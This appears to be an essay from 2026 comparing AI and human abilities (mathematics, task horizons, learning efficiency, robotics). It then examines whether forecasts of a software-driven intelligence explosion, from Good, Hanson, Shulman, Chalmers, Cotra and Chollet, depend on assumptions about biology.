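Software is now good at difficult mathematics. Epoch AI, a research institute, commissioned mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of hard problems with answers that a computer can check. Its hardest group, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

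Few if any mathematicians could match that score alone, because the problems come from so many specialities. But the two scores are for different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 to 43 problems. OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems. Every problem already had a known answer, whereas a working mathematician also has to decide which questions are worth asking.

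Persuasion is a less obvious example. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The research group METR measures how long a task AI systems can manage. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve, which in simplified form is

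chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs and b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is h, the length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours.

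METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks that long. In March it corrected its method, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A horizon of 16 hours does not mean that the AI works for 16 hours, or that anyone could rely on it for two days of work. If b were 1, a system with that horizon would fail at 20% of four-hour tasks. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which many jobs lack.

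### Where people still lead

People learn from far less data than language models do. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell estimates that a person thinks at about 10 tokens a second (a token is a short word or part of one), or about 10 billion tokens in 30 years. Leading companies rarely publish their training data any more, but Meta trained its open model Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, 1,500 times as many. Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, used 36 trillion. The gap is much larger if we count only the language people hear, because children learn to speak from fewer than 100 million words.

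Part of this gap comes from a choice about model size. Cannell points out that for roughly the same amount of computing, a company can train a network the size of a brain on one lifetime of data, or a network a hundredth of that size on far more. The smaller network ends up with much more knowledge than any person has, though he thought GPT-4 still lacked an expert's ability to reason about new problems. A trained model can also pick up some new tasks quickly. With the better of its two memory systems, Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people did, but it had already been trained on far more data than the human players had ever seen.

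People need less energy to train than large AI models do, but they don't always use less afterwards. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million processor-hours on chips rated at 700 watts, which comes to about 21,600 megawatt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses 5.3 megawatt-hours in 30 years, so the training run used as much energy as about 4,000 brains do in that time. But Meta can copy the trained model without repeating the training, while every person has to be educated separately.

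Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. A brain uses that much energy in 43 seconds, so Gemini probably uses less energy than a person's brain on a question that would take the person several minutes. AI systems that reason for hours about a single problem use far more energy.

Humans lead most clearly in physical skill. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, programs controlled a simulated robot in 50 household tasks, such as tidying and cooking. The winning program earned 26% of the available credit. Human operators had steered the same simulated robot through 10,000 recorded demonstrations of these tasks, so the shortfall was in the software, not the robot's body. Robots may well have improved since, but housework still seems much harder for AI than research mathematics.

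This pattern complicates a simple version of Yudkowsky's argument from evolution. He would expect machines to overtake people most easily in abilities that evolution has had little time to refine, and mathematics fits that expectation. But by the same reasoning, evolution may have left much less room for improvement in sight, balance and grip, which are hundreds of millions of years old.

### Whether learning from people counts as copying

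FrontierMath and METR's tests are good evidence that software can match or exceed skilled people at some intellectual work without emulating a brain. They don't show that software can match everything people do, and a robot's inability to tidy a kitchen is a good reason for caution. But anyone who says that a particular job requires a living brain now has to explain how it differs from the jobs that software already does.

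Cannell questions whether these systems work without copying brains. Engineers can train one network to imitate another from its inputs and outputs alone, a technique called distillation. He argues that language models imitate people in the same way, because they learn from text that people wrote. On his view they are partial copies of human minds, which would explain why they share some human weaknesses, such as being open to flattery and bad at multiplying large numbers.

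He is right that language models depend heavily on human work, and when one imitates a person's writing, it is simulating that person's behaviour in the sense used here. But imitation alone can't easily explain results better than those of the people imitated. Companies also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which rewards any method that works, whether or not a person would use it. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games, and beat the strongest existing programs.

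AlphaZero had a perfect simulator, since the rules of chess determine exactly what each move does and who has won. No such simulator exists for running a company or treating a patient. Software may need human examples to get started in such fields, even if it later surpasses the people who supplied them.

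## What forecasts of rapid software-driven growth assume about biology

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, which could do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Forecasters have since described several ways that such growth could start. Some rely on copying brains, some cite brains only as evidence of what is possible, and some barely mention them, so an objection from biology can defeat one forecast without affecting another.

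### Growth through copied minds

Whole brain emulation could speed up growth even if no copy were cleverer than the original person. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the blog posts in which they and two guests argued about such forecasts in late 2008. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden jump in machine intelligence.)

In his post "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to copy a brain once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail, but eventually one would produce a copy that was sane, cooperative and very expensive to run. Its makers would then look for parts of the simulation to simplify, checking each time that the copy stayed sane. Hanson thought this would cut the cost of running a copy by several orders of magnitude before further savings became hard to find.

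Once a copy costs less than a skilled worker's wages, its owners can profitably run as many as their computers can hold. They can also run each one faster. At 1,000 times human speed, a copy does a year's work in under nine hours. Hanson expected the economy to settle into a much faster rate of growth, as it had after farming and industry began. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) cites his prediction that the economy would double in between a month and a year. Hanson did not expect one project to take over the world, because its rivals would probably be no more than about a year behind.

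Carl Shulman, one of the guests, replied with "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". He pointed out that a project could copy its own best engineers and set them to work on making copies cheaper. In his model, *s* is the total research done so far, in researcher-years, *h* is the amount of computing hardware, and *e* is the number of copied researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

growth of *s* per year = *h* × *e*.

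With 1,000 units of hardware each running 10 copies, the project does 10,000 researcher-years of work in a year. If that work doubles *e*, the project does 20,000 the next year. Shulman thought that with enough hardware, such as a large share of a country's server farms, this feedback would become an explosion.

Hanson accused him of a basic economic confusion. Hanson argued that the copies are not free, because an owner who uses them gives up the wages they could earn elsewhere, and that other investors can pay for research too. Shulman answered that if only one project knew how to make cheap copies, it would get far more research for its money than anyone who had to hire people.

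Hanson and Yudkowsky both took it for granted that copying a brain would work, and this part of their dispute is about economics. For copies to drive rapid growth, simulating a brain must be both practical and cheap. A copy that cost a billion dollars a year and ran at a hundredth of human speed would be a major achievement in neuroscience, but it would not transform the economy. The savings Hanson expected depend on finding large amounts of biological detail that a mind can do without. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could find them without understanding how the mind worked, and thought that anyone who did understand it could also make the copies smarter. Nobody has yet emulated even a worm, so there is little evidence about how far the price could fall.

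### Evolution as a proof that it can be done

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) did not think that brain emulation alone would produce machines smarter than people, because making a copy of a brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Copies could still help by working fast or in large numbers on some other method of building such machines.

He also gave an argument that does not involve copying anything. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster. This argument uses the brain as proof that intelligence is possible, just as an early aircraft designer could have used a bird as proof that flight is possible.

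The argument could fail if evolution was extraordinarily lucky. Even if intelligent life arises on only one planet in a trillion, those who live there will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so our existence is weak evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce. Chalmers acknowledged that luck, or a history too long and complicated to repeat, could defeat the argument. He still thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it by 2040.

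He replied briefly to people who think that brains do something uncomputable. His argument doesn't require an artificial mind to be a computer program, so engineers could build a device that uses the same uncomputable process. This reply defends the possibility of artificial intelligence, but not of rapid growth through software. A company can copy a program onto thousands of machines in an afternoon, but it would have to manufacture, or perhaps grow, each of these devices.

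The argument that human-level machines will lead to far more intelligent ones also assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered challenging this assumption the most promising way to resist the argument. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, but the next machine improves on it by only 5%, and the gain keeps halving, the improvements never stop but together raise intelligence by only about 21%.

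### What brain size says about returns

Yudkowsky looked for evidence about such returns in human ancestry. Over roughly five million years, our ancestors' brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour keeping the saving, and brains would shrink. Brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that more thinking remained worthwhile even as brains became more efficient. In the same way, cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

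He adds that the steps toward modern humans did not each take ten times as long as the one before, and that our ancestors never needed brains a hundred times larger. He argues that if blind selection could keep improving minds at a fairly steady rate, minds that improve themselves should do so at an increasing rate.

This is reasonable evidence against the idea that every gain in intelligence requires an enormous increase in hardware, but much weaker evidence about AI research. Natural selection favors traits that lead to more surviving children, and a little extra cunning may have helped a lot in competition with other clever people without being much use for science. Language may account for a large part of our advantage over chimpanzees, because it let people build up knowledge over generations, and that gain may be available only once. Yudkowsky discusses both difficulties and admits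 that we can infer very little about the size of the returns from the fourfold growth. The fossil record also isn't evidence of how hard the next discovery in computer science will be.

### Cotra's biological yardsticks

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when someone could afford enough computing to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how many arithmetic operations the training would take, so she estimated the number from several biological quantities, which Epoch AI summarises.

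| Yardstick | What it assumes training requires | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computing as a brain does from birth to age 32 | About 10^24, before adjustments |
| Neural network | A network with about the computing power of a brain, trained the way engineers train networks now | 10^31 to 10^38 |
| Genome | A network with that computing power, but only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | About 10^33 |
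| Evolution | As much computing as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | About 10^41 |

The lifetime figure is simple arithmetic. Cotra's central estimate was that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, and 32 years is about 10^9 seconds. For the evolution figure, she assumed an average of about 10^21 animals, each with a nervous system as simple as a tiny worm's, over a billion years. (Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the higher figure of 10^45.)

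The neural network figures are much higher than the lifetime figure because artificial networks need far more experience than people do. Cotra assumed a network that does 10^16 operations for each second of experience, so 10^31 operations would give it 10^15 seconds, or about 30 million years. Her range is so wide because tasks differ in what she calls the horizon, the time it takes to find out whether a change to the network has helped. This takes a moment if the task is predicting the next word, but it could take years if the task is running a company, and the training would be correspondingly longer.

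The genome yardstick starts from roughly the same byte count as Kurzweil's argument, and it too leaves out what the cell and the environment supply. Cotra gave it a weight of only 10% and relied mostly on the neural network yardsticks. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, her median date for transformative AI was 2050, and she moved it to 2040 in August 2022.

Yudkowsky objected that brains and AI systems use computing so differently that the amount a brain needs can't be used to predict when AI will arrive. He had similarly written in 2013 that better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of hardware can do, so there is no fixed threshold to reach. He also expected researchers to find a new approach before the current one succeeded.

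Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra's date now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because she underestimated progress in algorithms. She based that part of the forecast largely on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed for a fixed result had halved about every 16 months. She assumed that efficiency would improve much more slowly for transformative AI, by about 30% a year, but training methods for leading models have become about three times as efficient each year. She expected the effective computing available for training, which also reflects growth in hardware, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A trillion-fold increase would take about 22 years at her rate and 12 at the actual rate.

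So the forecast went wrong because of an assumption about research, not brains. Even a large error about biology would have mattered less. If neurons do 100 times as much computing as Cotra thought, her lifetime and neural network figures rise 100-fold, but with 10.7-fold growth a year, that delays the date by only about two years.

The yardsticks remain mostly untested, because people do not agree that any system so far is transformative. The unadjusted lifetime figure was clearly too low for the methods of the time, since training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 took about 40 times as many operations and the model did not transform the world. Yudkowsky was right that the date was too late. But as Astral Codex Ten points out, the new approach he expected has not appeared, and progress has been smoother and easier to measure than his objection suggested.

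### AI that improves AI

The best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion does not depend on copying a brain or measuring AI against living things. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical paper critical of the idea, defines it as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems.

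Whether growth accelerates depends on the returns to research, which forecasters often represent by *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research behind it doubles. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Shulman's equation still applies, with AI systems in place of copied people.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of computers, and the first doubling of research takes 12 months. If *r* is 2, software is four times as efficient after that year, so the same computers can run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but with four times as many researchers it takes 6 months. If *r* is 0.5, software is only 1.4 times as efficient after the first year, and the next doubling takes 17 months.

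| Doublings of research | Time passed if *r* = 2 | Software efficiency | Time passed if *r* = 0.5 | Software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 4 times | 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 18 months | 16 times | 29 months | 2 times |
| 3 | 21 months | 64 times | 53 months | 2.8 times |
| 4 | 22.5 months | 256 times | 87 months | 4 times |

When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the example, efficiency would become infinite at 24 months, so in reality it would reach some limit before then. When *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and when it is below 1, progress continues but slows. In this simple model, extra hardware shortens all the intervals but can't turn slowing growth into accelerating growth, so Shulman's explosion would need high returns as well as many computers.

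Nobody knows *r* very precisely. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a middle estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The value depends heavily on which input to research is counted. Suppose software becomes three times as efficient each year. If the only input is researchers' work, and it grows by 50% a year, *r* is about 2.7. If the important input is computing for experiments, and it grows 3.6-fold a year, *r* is about 0.9. In the second case, millions of AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for computers to run their experiments.

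Biology enters these forecasts only through the assumption that AI systems can do the research, since none of these quantities describes an organism. For growth to be rapid, AI would also have to do nearly all of the research, because any step that still needs people limits the overall speed. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go at most ten times as fast.

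### Chollet on bodies and cultures

François Chollet, who designed the original ARC puzzles, attacked this forecast partly on biological grounds in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quotes much of the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published the same year by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works.

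Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialised. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long, because it is built to work with hands, a mouth and eyes that move with the head. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. Most of what people can do depends on language, books and tools that civilisation built up over thousands of years. A better brain alone would therefore achieve little, just as a faster conveyor belt doesn't speed up a factory if the other machines can't keep up. He added that people with very high IQs do not take over the world.

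Yudkowsky agreed that any mind needs experience of its surroundings, but denied that it must need much of it. People evolved on the savannah and can still walk on the Moon. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days and surpassed what people had learned over many centuries. He also thought that one can't infer much about what a very different mind could do from the small differences between human brains, since nobody could have predicted the Moon landings by studying the cleverest chimpanzee.

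His reply counts against the claim that intelligence can't outgrow the body and culture it came from. A language model also takes in a large part of human culture during training, so it doesn't start like a child alone in the forest. The example of Go is less convincing for AI research, because AI systems have no perfect simulator of research to practise in.

Chollet's point about bottlenecks holds up better, and it isn't mainly about biology. He claimed that science advances at a steady pace even as it uses more and more people and tools, which implies that returns are low. Yudkowsky blamed this mostly on badly run institutions, but he too expected bottlenecks. He guessed that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50-fold, and that making their computers 1,000 times faster would speed it up at most fivefold. A 50-fold speedup would still be an enormous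 change, so bottlenecks do not make the forecast growth harmless.

### Evidence from 2026

AI systems already do some AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so outsiders have reason to be cautious about them. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

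The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help.

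In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. This supports the view that choosing and judging research is harder to automate than carrying it out, though two cases can't establish a general rule.

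Automated research has not yet clearly sped up overall AI progress. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. Companies also spent much more on computing during that time, so software alone did not produce this progress. Acceleration is also hard to measure because, as Chalmers noted, the same growth can look steady on one scale of intelligence and explosive on another.

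A gain at one step can also shrink before it reaches the final product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

These results may not hold for long because the systems are improving quickly. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), a paper published in September by more than 20 researchers cites tentative extrapolations that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unpublished model, many with proofs that a computer can check. People still need to check many of these results, and mathematics requires no slow experiments, so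 success there is only partial evidence about AI research, though it does make it harder to argue that original research requires a living brain.

### Which objections weaken which forecasts

Most of the biological objections apply to copying brains. A few apply to the forecast of AI that improves AI, but only if some necessary part of AI research depends on the biological feature they describe.

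| Objection | Growth through emulation | Arguments and yardsticks from biology | AI that improves AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The genome doesn't contain the brain's design (Myers) | Little effect, since copying starts from a measured brain | Weakens the genome yardstick | No effect |
| Growth has no shortcut (Hiesinger) | Little effect, since the brain has already grown | Weakens the genome yardstick | No effect unless research needs human-type intelligence |
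| No algorithm can do what organisms do (Rosen, Jaeger, Roli and colleagues) | Fatal if true of brains | Chalmers's argument would support artificial minds but not software | Serious only if research needs the ability in question |
| Small errors grow in a chaotic brain | Rules out exact prediction, but not a working copy | No effect | No effect |
| Nobody can model a complex system well enough (Landgrebe and Smith) | Fatal if true | Little effect, since evolution used no model | No effect unless intelligence requires emulation |
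| Wiring diagrams leave out molecules and signals that matter | Causes delay and higher costs, and could be fatal | Could raise the estimate of a brain's computing | No effect |
| The brain is close to the limits of efficiency (Cannell) | Makes copies expensive to run | Weakens the case that evolution left easy gains | Limits savings in energy, but not larger machines |
| Intelligence depends on body, environment and culture (Chollet) | Copies would need a simulated body and surroundings | Weakens comparisons based on brains alone | Slows growth if research needs long contact with the world |
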